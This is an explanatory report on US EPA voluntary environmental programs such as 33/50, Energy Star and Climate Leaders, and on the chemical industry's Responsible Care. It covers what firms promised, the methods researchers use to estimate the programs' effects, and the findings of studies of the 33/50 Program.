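# US EPA voluntary environmental programs: what they achieved and what regulation followed

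## What were these programs, and what did firms promise?

In a voluntary environmental program, firms promise to cut pollution or energy use by more than the law requires, and no firm has to take part. People debating voluntary AI commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law requires AI developers to make, cite these programs because the promises have the same legal form. The environmental programs are also old enough for researchers to compare what firms promised with what they did, in one case using records for each plant and year.

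This report mainly covers four American programs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up three of them: the 33/50 Program for toxic chemicals in 1991, Energy Star for energy efficiency in 1992 and Climate Leaders for greenhouse gases in 2002. The chemical industry's trade association adopted the fourth, Responsible Care, in 1988 and still runs it.

### Three kinds of voluntary program

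Such programs are usually classified by who sets the terms. In a public voluntary program, a government agency sets them and invites firms to join. In a negotiated agreement, the agency and the firms bargain over them. In industry self-regulation, which Coglianese and Nash (2016) call a unilateral agreement in *Motivating Without Mandates*, a trade association or a single firm sets its own terms without direct input from government. Responsible Care is self-regulation, and the three EPA programs are public voluntary programs. These categories overlap in practice. Morgenstern and Pizer, writing in *Resources*, a Washington research institute's magazine, observe that virtually every program involves some dialogue between government and firms, and Climate Leaders members negotiated their individual goals with EPA.

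Negotiated agreements are rare in the United States, though common in Europe. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004), in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*, found only two at the federal level. One was Project XL, which gave a firm relief from an existing rule if it could show better environmental performance than the rule would have produced. Mazurek points out in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* that Congress had never given EPA the power to grant that relief, so a firm that accepted it risked a lawsuit. Intel's agreement took 17 months and more than 100 official meetings to settle, and cost the company and the government a combined $588,000.

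A program that left existing rules alone avoided all this, which was part of its attraction around 1990. Brouhle and colleagues cite four pressures listed by the economists Maxwell and Lyon: a growing and increasingly complex body of legislation, new science and technology, cuts in regulators' budgets, and lawsuits by citizens. Ordinary regulation of chemicals was also slow. According to Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, by 1986 federal regulators had completed testing rules for only 26 existing chemicals and restricted just one class of chemicals as an unreasonable risk. A voluntary program needed no rulemaking, and Arora and Cason (1994), in *Resources*, add that it spared EPA the expense of monitoring and enforcement. Voluntary programs also appealed for greenhouse gases because EPA had limited authority over them under the Clean Air Act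 and politicians had little desire for strict standards. By 2004, more than a third of US voluntary initiatives dealt with global warming.

Participation grew from 400 organizations in 1991 to 6,882 in 1996, according to Mazurek. The number of programs is less certain. EPA reported about 75 in 2003 and 133 in 2005. *Voluntary Programs Could Benefit from Internal Policy Controls* (2007), a report by EPA's Office of Inspector General, attributes the rise to changing definitions. When the Inspector General's staff asked EPA's offices to list their national voluntary programs, most asked what a voluntary program was.

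Auditors for the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Partnership Programs May Expand EPA's Influence* (2006) settled on 54 programs run from headquarters and surveyed their managers, who reported combined annual budgets of $352 million. Coglianese and Nash use that total to show that voluntary programs are not cheap. But more than $209 million of it belongs to a single water pollution program that gives grants to states, and some EPA offices did not regard that program as voluntary. The other 53 shared about $143 million. Most were small, with a median budget of $492,500 and a median staff of 2.65 full-time posts, and 30 percent required no commitment from participants. The auditors did not check the managers' answers independently.

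### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Arora and Cason put the toll at more than 2,500 people killed and some 50,000 permanently disabled. Americans who lived near chemical plants wanted to know what chemicals the plants held and released. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986.

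Most of the act dealt with preparing for accidents. Late in the drafting, Congress added a little-noticed requirement that manufacturers tell the public each year how much of each listed chemical they routinely release. These releases are mostly intentional and legal. EPA collects the reports in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Graham and Miller write that neither EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest at the time, because publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

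Under the original rules, a facility had to report if it belonged to one of the specified manufacturing industries, had at least 10 full-time employees, and in a year either manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. The list began with just over 320 chemicals, and reporting started in 1987. According to EPA's *1999 Toxics Release Inventory*, federal facilities were added from 1994, the list nearly doubled, and seven more industries began to report in 1998, including metal mining, coal mining and electric utilities that burn coal or oil.

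The first figures embarrassed some large companies. Monsanto, which was breaking no environmental standard, discovered that it was among the country's biggest polluters and pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90 percent by the end of 1992. Citizen groups paid for a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that named the top ten corporate polluters of land, water and air. Companies named in it went straight to EPA with their own pledges, before the agency had a voluntary program for toxic chemicals.

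The inventory gave researchers figures for members and non-members alike, which most voluntary programs lack, because a plant has to file the same form whether or not its parent firm has joined a program. The figures begin before 33/50 did and are reported by plant and chemical, so researchers can compare the chemicals a program targeted with the ones it left out. The inventory omits small plants, and it omits mines and power stations before 1998. It also counts pounds without adjusting for toxicity, so a pound of mercury counts the same as a pound of toluene. Companies may correct old reports at any time, which changes the totals. For example, EPA estimated in 1991 that the 1988 quantity of the 17 chemicals in the 33/50 Program was 1.4 billion pounds, but in 1999 it put the 1988 quantity at 1.496 billion.

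### The 33/50 Program

EPA sent out the first invitations in early 1991 and closed the program at the end of 1995. It wrote to the chief executives of parent firms because they made the pledges, although their facilities did the polluting. Any company could join if one of its facilities reported any of 17 chemicals to the TRI. EPA chose highly toxic chemicals that industry handled in large volumes and whose pollution it thought could be prevented at the source. Eleven were organic compounds, mostly solvents. Six of these contain chlorine: trichloroethylene, tetrachloroethylene, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, dichloromethane, chloroform and carbon tetrachloride. Five do not: toluene, xylenes, benzene, methyl ethyl ketone and methyl isobutyl ketone. The rest of the 17 were cadmium, chromium, lead, mercury and nickel, each with its compounds, and cyanides.

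The name comes from two national goals, a 33 percent cut in releases and transfers of these chemicals by 1992 and a 50 percent cut by 1995, both against a 1988 baseline. That meant a drop from 1,496 million pounds to 1,002 million and then to 748 million. "Releases and transfers" covered whatever a plant put into air, water, land or underground wells, plus what it shipped elsewhere for treatment or disposal. Shipments for recycling, or for burning to recover energy, did not count. The national totals included plants whose parent firms never joined, and the baseline year came three years before the first invitation, so both facts matter in judging how much of any reduction to credit to the program.

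EPA invited about 7,500 companies to join the program, and 1,294 did, according to its final record (EPA 1999). (Arora and Cason, writing while recruitment was still going on, put the number of invitations at more than 8,000.) EPA tried hardest to recruit the largest polluters, which it called the "Top 600," although the group shrank to 509 companies once the mailing lists improved. Of these, 328 joined, compared with 959 of the roughly 7,000 smaller companies, which received less follow-up. Members made up 13 percent of eligible companies, but their plants accounted for more than 60 percent of the 1988 releases and transfers.

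Companies joined 33/50 by letter, and each chose its own target and timetable. EPA set percentage reductions only as national goals, so Mazurek's statement that firms could cut as much or as little as they saw fit is more accurate than Brouhle and colleagues' description of EPA dictating the reductions. Some companies tied their targets to production or picked a different baseline year, some promised to use less of a chemical without saying how much less they would release, and others gave no number. EPA says that 1,066 members set measurable goals against a 1988 baseline, yet in its table of results it could calculate a pledge for only 779. The pledges EPA could measure totaled 370 million pounds, a little under half of what the companies that made them had reported for 1988.

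In return, members got publicity, awards for outstanding work, regional workshops and access to an EPA exchange of technical information. EPA said it would not go easier on them in inspections or enforcement. Members faced no penalty for falling short and could drop their pledges without legal consequence. When EPA announced the first 236 members, William Reilly, then head of the agency, called the program "a promising experiment to see if voluntary goals can work" alongside conventional regulation (EPA 1991).

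### Energy Star

EPA launched Energy Star in 1992, and the Department of Energy became a partner in 1996. Control of the program was transferred in 2026. Energy Star includes three schemes with different participants and promises.

The labeled products came first and are by far the best known. EPA writes an energy specification for a category of product, such as computers or refrigerators, and a manufacturer that signs an agreement with the agency may put the Energy Star label on any model that meets it. The promise covers only the labeled models, so a company can also sell inefficient ones without the label and remain a partner. By 2004 Energy Star had more than 8,000 partner firms and labels in over 40 product categories, according to Brouhle and colleagues. Manufacturers at first vouched for their own test results, but since 2011 a third party has had to certify that each labeled model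 meets the specification.

Buildings have a separate track, which Mazurek dates to 1994, with a version for new homes from 1995. The owner of an office block or a school enters its energy bills into an EPA online tool, which scores the building from 1 to 100 against similar buildings nationwide. A score of 75 means the building performs better than about three quarters of them. Buildings that score 75 or more earn the label once a licensed engineer or architect has verified the figures.

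Industrial plants mostly joined through Climate Wise, which EPA started in 1993 for manufacturers and other industrial firms outside the utility sector. Each firm estimated its baseline emissions, named the steps it would take and periodically reported its progress. EPA encouraged firms to choose at least some steps from a checklist that included boiler modifications and waste-heat recovery. According to Morgenstern and Pizer, EPA renamed the program and moved it under Energy Star in 1999–2000. The agency later let plants in certain industries earn their own label under the same 75-point test.

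The reward for products, buildings and plants is the label and the publicity that goes with it, and the penalty for failing is losing the label. The data are much more limited than those in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Products are tested in a laboratory, which gives little information about how they perform in people's homes, and EPA receives a building's utility bills through the program only if the owner chooses to enter them.

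### Climate Leaders

Climate Leaders opened in February 2002 with 11 companies, as part of President George W. Bush's plan to slow the growth of US greenhouse gas emissions without mandatory limits. Companies of any size and sector could join for free. The program had 35 members by the end of that year and 74 by November 2005, and EPA closed it in 2011.

Members promised to do more things than in 33/50. According to *Frequent Questions*, EPA's guide for companies, a member had to compile an inventory of its emissions of six greenhouse gases: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, hydrofluorocarbons, perfluorocarbons and sulfur hexafluoride. The inventory covered the whole company, at least within the United States, including small sources such as propane used in forklifts. The member also wrote a plan for keeping the inventory accurate, set a reduction goal for the next five to ten years,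 and reported to EPA annually. EPA offered up to 60 hours of free technical help with the first inventory, permission to use the program's logo, and national publicity.

Each company proposed its own goal and settled it with EPA, which required it to be clearly better than the performance EPA projected for the company's sector. The goal could be a cut in total emissions or in intensity, meaning emissions per unit of output or revenue. A growing company could meet an intensity goal while its total emissions rose. The goals are hard to add together or rank because they differed in measure, geographic scope and time period. For example, the electricity company Cinergy pledged to cut its total US emissions by 5 percent between 2000 and 2010, and the drug maker Pfizer pledged to cut its worldwide emissions per dollar of revenue by 35 percent between 2000 and 2007.

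*Climate Change* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows how these steps worked in practice. EPA expected companies to set a goal within about two years of joining. By November 2005, 38 of the 74 members had set one, and 13 of the 36 without a goal had joined in 2002. EPA reviewed inventories and visited at least one site per company, unless the company hired an outside verifier, but it had finalized only 11 inventories by November 2005. EPA officials said they would phone a company that fell behind, then send a letter, then remove it from the program. They had no written policy on when to take any of these actions, and they had not removed any companies.

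Climate Leaders checked its data, while 33/50 relied on the TRI and planned no further checks. But Climate Leaders collected data only from members, so anyone comparing members with nonmembers had to find the nonmembers' emissions figures elsewhere.

### Responsible Care

The idea behind Responsible Care slightly predates the Bhopal disaster, although the program is usually described as the chemical industry's response to it. Canada's chemical producers published their first statement of commitment in February 1984, ten months before the disaster, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. Their board later voted unanimously to make the statement mandatory, although 96 percent of members had already signed. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted the program as an obligation of membership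 in 1988, on October 31 according to the trade magazine Quality Digest.

By then Bhopal and other accidents had badly damaged the industry's standing. Jennifer Nash, in a 2002 chapter on trade association codes, argues that associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe or unable to control themselves, and that the public's low opinion of chemical companies led to Responsible Care. She also notes that firms can enjoy many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without belonging, so a burdensome code gives them a reason to leave. Responsible Care was voluntary only in that companies could choose whether to belong to the association, since all members had to take part.

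Members promised to follow six codes of management practice. The Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care®* lists them as community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, distribution, employee health and safety, and product stewardship, which concerns a chemical's hazards after it leaves the plant. The first code, for example, required each facility that handled hazardous materials to maintain an outreach program and answer the public's questions. The codes covered how to manage a plant but set no common target for cutting pollution. Brouhle and colleagues attribute such vagueness in industry-run programs generally to antitrust law, which makes associations wary of prescribing specific actions or outcomes to competing firms.

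Through the 1990s, members assessed themselves against the codes and reported the results to the association. Members shared in whatever reputation the program earned, and the heaviest penalty was loss of membership. The association later rebuilt the program around management systems checked by independent auditors, and by 2006, according to GAO, it required every member to have this certification. Neither version published each plant's pollution, so researchers use the TRI, to which chemical plants report whether or not their parent firms belong to the association.

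| | 33/50 Program | Energy Star | Climate Leaders | Responsible Care (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1991–1995 | 1992 on | 2002–2011 | 1988 on |
| Run by | EPA | EPA, with the Department of Energy; changed hands in 2026 | EPA | Chemical industry association |
| Open to | Companies reporting any of 17 chemicals | Manufacturers, building owners, industrial plants | Any company | Association members, for whom it is compulsory |
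| Promise | Self-chosen cut in releases and transfers | Meet an efficiency specification or score | Company-wide inventory and a goal agreed with EPA | Follow six management codes |
| Data | TRI: public, by plant, members and non-members | Product tests, building and plant energy use | Annual company inventories, members only | Self-assessment, later outside audits |
| Reward | Publicity, awards, technical help | Use of the label | Publicity, logo, technical help | Shared reputation, association membership |
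| Penalty for failing | None | Loss of the label | Removal possible; none by November 2005 | At most, loss of membership |

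## Why can't members simply be compared with non-members?

*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that members of the 33/50 Program cut their releases of the 17 targeted chemicals by 59.3 percent between 1990 and 1996, while companies that did not join cut theirs by 42.9 percent. The difference of about 16 percentage points may not measure the program's effect, because companies chose whether to join. Innes and Sam warn that those that joined may have been more likely to cut pollution anyway. A difference that comes from who joins, rather than from the program, is called a selection effect.

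### What researchers are trying to measure

The effect of a program on a member is the member's actual releases minus its counterfactual releases, meaning what the same firm would have released had it not joined:

effect on a member = actual releases − counterfactual releases

A negative number means that the program reduced pollution. If a member released 70 tons and would otherwise have released 80, the effect is −10 tons. Adding up the members gives the total:

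total effect on members = number of members × average effect per member

By this formula, a program that cuts releases by 2 tons at each of 1,000 members achieves as much as one that cuts them by 40 tons at each of 50 members. The average can hide large differences between members. For example, *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) estimates that joining 33/50 lowered releases at the more polluting plants and, in one of its two samples, raised them at the cleaner ones.

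Researchers can observe a plant's outcome with participation or without it, but never both, as Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) point out in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*. Random assignment would get around this. If an agency drew lots to decide which firms could join, the two groups would differ only by chance, and the firms left out would show what the members would have done without the program. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* recommends starting new programs this way, perhaps on a pilot scale. However, 33/50, Climate Leaders, Energy Star and Responsible Care were open to any firm that met the entry conditions, so none of them had a randomly chosen comparison group.

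Harrison also distinguishes the counterfactual from two other benchmarks. Sponsors often report the change since a base year, which includes whatever firms would have done anyway. Because a voluntary program can be better than nothing and still do less than a binding rule, policymakers choosing between the two need to know what the rule would have achieved, which is even harder to estimate.

### An invented example

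Suppose that ten firms each release 100 tons of a solvent a year. Three of them have already begun to replace an old process, which will cut their releases to 60 tons each in five years. The other seven will fall to 90 tons each over the same period. EPA opens a voluntary program, and the first three firms join because they can meet its pledge without changing their plans. Five years later, members have cut releases by 40 percent and non-members by 10 percent. Crediting the program with the difference would attribute to it a reduction of 30 tons per member, or 90 tons in all. The true effect is zero, because the three firms would have reached 60 tons without it.

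Now suppose the three firms that join are the industry's heaviest polluters. Each releases 200 tons a year, and they join to improve their image. Their output is growing, so without the program each would release 220 tons in five years. Because of the program, they install new controls and each releases 180 tons instead. Members and non-members have both cut releases by 10 percent, so the raw gap is zero, even though the program prevented 120 tons of pollution a year.

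| | Fast cutters join | Heavy polluters join |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per member at the start | 100 tons | 200 tons |
| Actual releases after five years | 60 tons | 180 tons |
| Counterfactual releases after five years | 60 tons | 220 tons |
| Cut by members | 40% | 10% |
| Cut by non-members | 10% | 10% |
| Raw gap | 30 points | 0 |
| True effect per member | 0 | −40 tons |
| Total effect on three members | 0 | −120 tons |

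Evaluators of 1970s energy conservation programs argued over whether comparing members with non-members more often overstates or understates a program's benefits. Harrison recounts that one group expected the comparison always to overstate them, because the people who can act most cheaply are the ones who join. Another evaluator, Keating, replied that people may join because they need the program's help, and without it would have done less than those who stayed out. Harrison thinks Keating's argument fits programs that pay subsidies and turn away anyone who has already made the investment. A program that offers only recognition accepts firms that have already paid for their cuts, so overstatement is more likely.

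Companies that join a program may already have been performing better or worse than those that don't, and the direction of the difference can change within a single program. In 2001 EPA began an initiative, later called the Coal Combustion Products Partnership, to persuade power companies to sell their coal ash for use in concrete and other products instead of dumping it. *Evaluating Voluntary Programs with Spillovers* (Lange 2008) shows that the companies that signed up at the start had been reusing less of their ash than others, while those that joined later had been reusing the most.

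### How researchers estimate the counterfactual

The simplest method is regression with controls. The researcher fits an equation that predicts each firm's releases from its membership, size, industry and other recorded traits, and uses the coefficient on membership as the estimate of the program's effect. This assumes that no unrecorded trait affects both joining and pollution. In the invented example where the fast cutters join, controlling for size and industry does not help, because the researcher would also need data on which firms were replacing their old process. Controlling for a trait can also distort the estimate if the program itself changes that trait. Morgenstern and colleagues found that fast-growing plants were more likely to join, so they controlled for each plant's growth after it joined. This would have distorted their result if membership had affected growth, but they thought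 that unlikely.

Regression deals only with traits that researchers can see. The two-step selection correction, which the economist James Heckman developed, tries to deal with hidden ones as well. The researcher starts with an equation for joining:

a firm joins if δZ + v > 0

Here Z stands for the firm's recorded traits, δ for the weight of each trait, and v for everything unrecorded that makes the firm more or less likely to join. A firm that joined although its recorded traits made this improbable must have had a high v. From each firm's traits and its actual decision, the researcher calculates the expected value of v, written λ, and adds it to the equation for the outcome:

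Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂D + αλ + ε

Y is the outcome, such as releases, X is the set of controls, and D is 1 for members and 0 for non-members. The term αλ accounts for the part of the hidden traits that affects both joining and the outcome, so β₂ should measure the effect of membership alone.

The correction requires the hidden factors in the two equations to follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. It also needs at least one variable in Z that affects joining but not the outcome directly. Without a good one, λ contains little information beyond the controls, and the equation cannot separate its effect from that of membership. Morgenstern and colleagues had this problem with Climate Wise, EPA's earlier climate program for manufacturers. They used a plant's distance from the nearest regional EPA office and local membership in an environmental group, but neither predicted joining well. The estimated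 effect on electricity spending ranged from −76 percent for plants that joined in 1999 to +82 percent for those that joined in 1994. They distrusted these figures and relied on matching, which put the effect below 10 percent.

An instrumental variable is a factor that influences whether a firm joins but has no other effect on its pollution. Suppose an agency draws lots and invites half of all eligible firms. Of the invited firms, 30 percent join, while none of the others do, and the invited firms release on average 6 tons less than the others. If the invitation matters only because it leads firms to join, the whole difference comes from the 30 percent that joined, and the effect is 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 tons per member. This figure applies only to firms that joined because of the invitation, and other firms might respond differently.

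Good instruments are hard to find. EPA invited the largest polluters to 33/50 first, so the date of an invitation partly reflects how much a company polluted. Data can show whether an instrument predicts joining, but the researcher has to argue that it affects pollution in no other way. An invitation can fail this requirement. In 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest emitters of toxic chemicals to join its Tox-Minus program. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, a draft study by Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2013), found signs that an invitation led plants to cut their air emissions whether or not they joined.

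Matching pairs each member with a non-member that looked the same before the program began. It is hard to find two plants that agree in size, industry, location and energy use, so researchers usually combine these traits into a single number, the probability that a plant with those traits would join. They then pair plants with similar probabilities and compare what happened to the two plants in each pair. Matching doesn't need an instrument or a correct formula linking every trait to pollution, but like regression, it assumes that the recorded traits capture everything important about who joins.

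Matching also needs non-members that resemble the members. Morgenstern and colleagues had plenty to choose from, because members were only about 1 percent of the plants in their Census data. In the invented example, all three fast cutters join, leaving no similar non-members. A researcher can either drop members that have no close match or accept looser matches and compare firms that are less alike. In the Ohio study, Griffiths and colleagues varied how close a match had to be to see whether the results changed.

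They then compared the matched groups before and after the program began. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Subtracting each group's starting level removes any fixed difference between them, such as the greater size of members' plants. The result equals the program's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. The fast cutters in the invented example would have cut more than non-members anyway, so the formula gives (60 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30 tons, the same false effect as the raw gap. For the heavy polluters it gives (180 − 200) − (90 − 100) = −10 tons, although the true effect is −40 tons. The same comparison in percentages gives zero, so the choice of unit can decide whether a program appears to work. Researchers can check whether the groups' trends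 differed before the program, which is why Innes and Sam included 1989 and 1990 in their study of 33/50. Similar earlier trends are reassuring, but they cannot rule out another change that happened just as the program began, such as the arrival of a new chief executive who both joined the program and ordered cuts.

Pollution also changes slowly, because a plant runs the same equipment from one year to the next. A dynamic panel model allows for this by following many plants over several years:

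releases this year = ρ × releases last year + β × membership + controls + the plant's fixed traits + chance

If ρ is 0.8 and β is −2 tons, joining cuts a plant's annual releases by 2 tons in the first year and, if the plant remains a member, eventually by 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 tons. Ordinary regression gives wrong answers because last year's releases already reflect the plant's fixed traits. Researchers therefore work with changes from year to year, which removes those traits, and use releases from two or more years earlier as instruments. The method assumes that a chance event, such as a breakdown, does not affect releases for several years running. It also works poorly when releases hardly change or the data cover only a few years. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) used a model of this kind for 33/50, with data for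 1991 to 1995.

### Baselines, other laws and reporting rules

Measuring reductions from a year before a program began credits the program with cuts that firms had already made. Harrison calculates that more than a quarter of the reductions reported for 33/50, which used a 1988 baseline, came before the program started. Measured from 1990, the drop by 1995 was 47 percent instead of 55 percent. A similar Canadian program, the Accelerated Reduction/Elimination of Toxics, opened in 1994 and let each plant choose its own base year from 1988 on. A plant could therefore pick a year in which its releases were unusually high. Members reported a 67 percent reduction by the end of 1998, about half of which came before the program opened.

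Other laws may also reduce the pollutants that a voluntary program targets. Two of the 33/50 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was already phasing them out. They accounted for 27 percent of the reductions between 1990 and 1995, according to EPA figures that Harrison cites. Comparing members with non-members removes such a law's effect only if the law affected both groups equally. If members had used more of the two chemicals, the phase-out would look like an effect of the program. Researchers can leave out the regulated chemicals or add measures of how strictly regulators treated each plant.

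Reductions credited to one policy may be due to another. Harrison and Antweiler found that on-site releases at plants that reported to Canada's public inventory of toxic releases every year fell 37 percent between 1993 and 1998. Many people attributed the drop to publicity. But when Harrison and Antweiler excluded pulp and paper mills, which faced new national rules, and one Quebec factory that had changed its process after enforcement action, releases at the remaining plants rose 7 percent. Harrison acknowledges that they might have risen even more without the inventory.

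Changes in reporting can also look like changes in pollution. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower reported releases even when actual releases stay the same. A plant can also avoid reporting waste by reclassifying it, for instance as material for recycling. These changes cancel out if members and non-members make them equally often, but a company that has publicly promised a reduction has more reason to make them. In Canada, by contrast, the national totals may understate how far releases fell, because some older plants began reporting only when they learned that they had to. Researchers can limit the problem by keeping the list of chemicals fixed and following only plants that reported every year, but this leaves out plants that opened or closed.

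### When a program changes non-members too

All the methods above use non-members to show what members would have done without the program. They fail if the program changes non-members as well. The full effect then has two parts:

total effect = (members × average effect on members) + (non-members × average effect on non-members)

Suppose a program has 100 members and 900 non-members, and it leads each of them to release 5 tons less pollution. Comparing the two groups' reductions would show no effect, even though the program prevented 5,000 tons. In *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) therefore separate the effect of participation from the program's total impact. Using data from the 33/50 program, they show that ignoring the effect on non-members can lead researchers to significantly underestimate that impact.

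If firms take a voluntary program as a warning that a binding rule will follow unless pollution falls, members and non-members both have a reason to act, because the rule would apply to both. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, studied an EPA program for metal finishers and found no robust evidence that members cut emissions more than non-members. Their measure of regulatory threat was correlated with reductions in both groups. This is evidence that the threat influenced firms, but not that the program did, because regulators can threaten a rule without running a voluntary program.

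Technical advice can also spread to non-members. Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, argue that after the early phases of even a successful program, it may be impossible to detect a difference between participants and non-participants. Bui and Kapon (2012), in *The impact of voluntary programs on polluting behavior*, found that in pollution prevention programs such information spread mainly through industry networks, and less between neighboring plants. This makes matching difficult, because a non-member in the same industry is the most natural match for a member but also the most likely to have picked up the program's advice.

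A program can also affect non-members through inspections. Zhang and Khanna cite evidence that regulators shift inspections from members to non-members once a program begins, and argue that public pressure on non-members rises too. Non-members then pollute less than they would have without the program, so comparing the two groups understates how much the members improved.

A useless program would also produce no gap between members and non-members, so its defenders need evidence that non-members changed because of it. Lange proposes two conditions. Both groups must improve after the program begins, allowing for other causes and earlier behavior, and something must link the improvement among non-members to the program. Lange applied them to fly ash, the largest type of coal ash, at power plants between 1996 and 2005. Members did not increase their reuse of ash more than non-members, so the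 program failed the usual test. But reuse rose overall, and it rose more among non-members in states with many members than in states with few. The program had also recruited buyers of ash, and a buyer that learned about ash through the program might order it from a local plant that had never joined.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Cement factories were running close to capacity in those years, and ash can replace some of the cement in concrete, so demand for ash would have grown anyway. Lange controlled for cement prices and imports, but states with many members may have differed in other ways. The study also left out companies that joined late, because their joining dates were unavailable.

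### Firm data and facility data

EPA recognized a parent firm as a member of 33/50 even if only one of its facilities took part. The firm's other facilities could therefore leave the work to that one and still share the good publicity. Researchers who add up all of a firm's facilities measure whether the company as a whole polluted less, but a cut at one facility may not show up in the total if the others did nothing. Facility data show that cut, but researchers then have to decide which facilities count as members. Some counted every facility of a member firm. Vidovic and Khanna had records of which facilities had made their own commitments to EPA, and counted only those.

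The two kinds of data also give plants different weights. A firm might have one plant that releases 900 tons and nine that release 10 tons each. If the large plant cuts its releases by 10 percent and the small ones cut theirs by half, the firm's total falls by about 14 percent, but the average cut per plant is 46 percent. Both figures are correct, but the change in the firm's total is a better measure of how much pollution people were spared.

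The choice of comparison plants also matters. Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 facilities owned by 197 member firms, and compared those that had made their own commitment with those that had not. This controls for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. But a parent firm that kept its pledge had to cut releases somewhere, possibly at plants that had made no commitment. The two groups of plants could therefore show the same decline even if the pledge had caused all of it. In another study of 33/50, Bi and Khanna also included plants whose parent firms never joined and, according to Zhang and Khanna, found that the program worked at the plant level but not at the firm level.

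## Did firms in the 33/50 Program cut toxic releases more than others?

EPA announced that the program had met its final goal a year early. National releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals had fallen to half their 1988 level by 1994, according to agency figures that Vidovic and Khanna cite. Members made larger cuts than non-members between 1990 and 1996, 59.3 percent compared with 42.9 percent. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death*, cite an earlier EPA comparison of 51 percent for members and 38 percent for non-members.

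More than a quarter of the national decline since 1988 came before the program began, so the program cannot have caused that part. Innes and Sam report that releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by more than 52 percent between 1990 and 1996, or by more than 45 percent without the two ozone-depleting chemicals, while releases of the other chemicals in the TRI fell by 25.3 percent. But non-members also cut the targeted chemicals, by 42.9 percent, so membership cannot explain the whole decline. The program may have influenced those firms too. Congress had also classed the chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, which gave every firm that used them reason to expect binding limits.

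Members produced 58.8 percent of the 1990 releases. If they had cut only as fast as non-members, the national total would have fallen by about 43 percent instead of 52. So even if the program caused the whole gap between the two groups, it would account for less than a fifth of the national decline, leaving aside any effect on non-members.

### Who joined, and why?

Firms that joined the program were much larger polluters than those that declined. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a supplement to Vidovic and Khanna's (2011) study of facilities, compares 197 members with 171 non-members. In 1990 the average member released 2.13 million pounds of the targeted chemicals, compared with 0.29 million for the average non-member. Members owned about 16 plants each, compared with 6 for non-members, and inspectors visited members more often. Two thirds of members were in the first group EPA invited, compared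 with 13 percent of non-members.

Researchers disagree about what these firms hoped to gain. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and concluded that firms had strong incentives: public recognition, and the chance to avoid legal liabilities and the costs of complying with mandatory rules. Innes and Sam doubt that recognition mattered much, because the public heard little about the program and even a researcher had to make an effort to get the members' names. In their data, firms that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join than other firms.

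They found stronger evidence that firms joined to improve their relations with regulators. About half the firms in the sample joined, and a firm that had faced a Clean Air Act enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to do so. Firms with more inspections were also more likely to join, as were firms linked to more Superfund sites, which are contaminated sites that the government can make polluters pay to clean up.

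Studies disagree on whether firms were more likely to join the program where environmental groups were stronger. Innes and Sam found that firms in states with more Sierra Club members per person were more likely to join, which they interpret as an attempt to discourage the groups from lobbying for stricter rules. Vidovic and Khanna found the opposite for firms, and they report that Bi and Khanna did so for plants. One possible reason for the opposite result is that strong environmental groups make joining riskier, because they may accuse participants of greenwashing, or claiming an environmental record they have not earned.

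Critics suspected that firms joined to get credit for cuts they had already made. Innes and Sam found that members had cut their releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, while non-members had cut theirs by 35.5 percent. However, the averages in Vidovic and Khanna's supplement imply that members had cut about 24 percent before the program and non-members about 12 percent. Innes and Sam weighted each chemical by its toxicity, while Vidovic and Khanna's averages are in unweighted pounds, and the two samples contain different firms, so the suspicion remains unresolved.

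### Studies of firms

Two economists named Khanna have studied this question and mostly reached opposite conclusions. Madhu Khanna, in separate papers with Damon and with Bi, found that the program reduced releases. Neha Khanna and Vidovic twice found that it did not, although Neha Khanna's later work with Zhang found an effect at some plants.

Khanna and Damon compared members and non-members in the chemical industry from 1989 to 1993 and corrected for selection. According to Innes and Sam, they estimated that the program reduced members' releases by less than 19 percent, but did not account for year effects, which are separate terms in the equation for each year that capture changes affecting all firms, such as a recession or a new technology. Without these terms, a general decline that begins around the same time as a program can be mistaken for the program's effect.

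In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) studied manufacturers from 19 industry groups that EPA had invited to join the program in 1991. They concluded that the decline in releases between 1991 and 1995 came from a trend independent of the program. Bi and Khanna (2008) report in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* that the effect Khanna and Damon had found disappeared once the analysis accounted for year effects and for cuts firms had made before the program.

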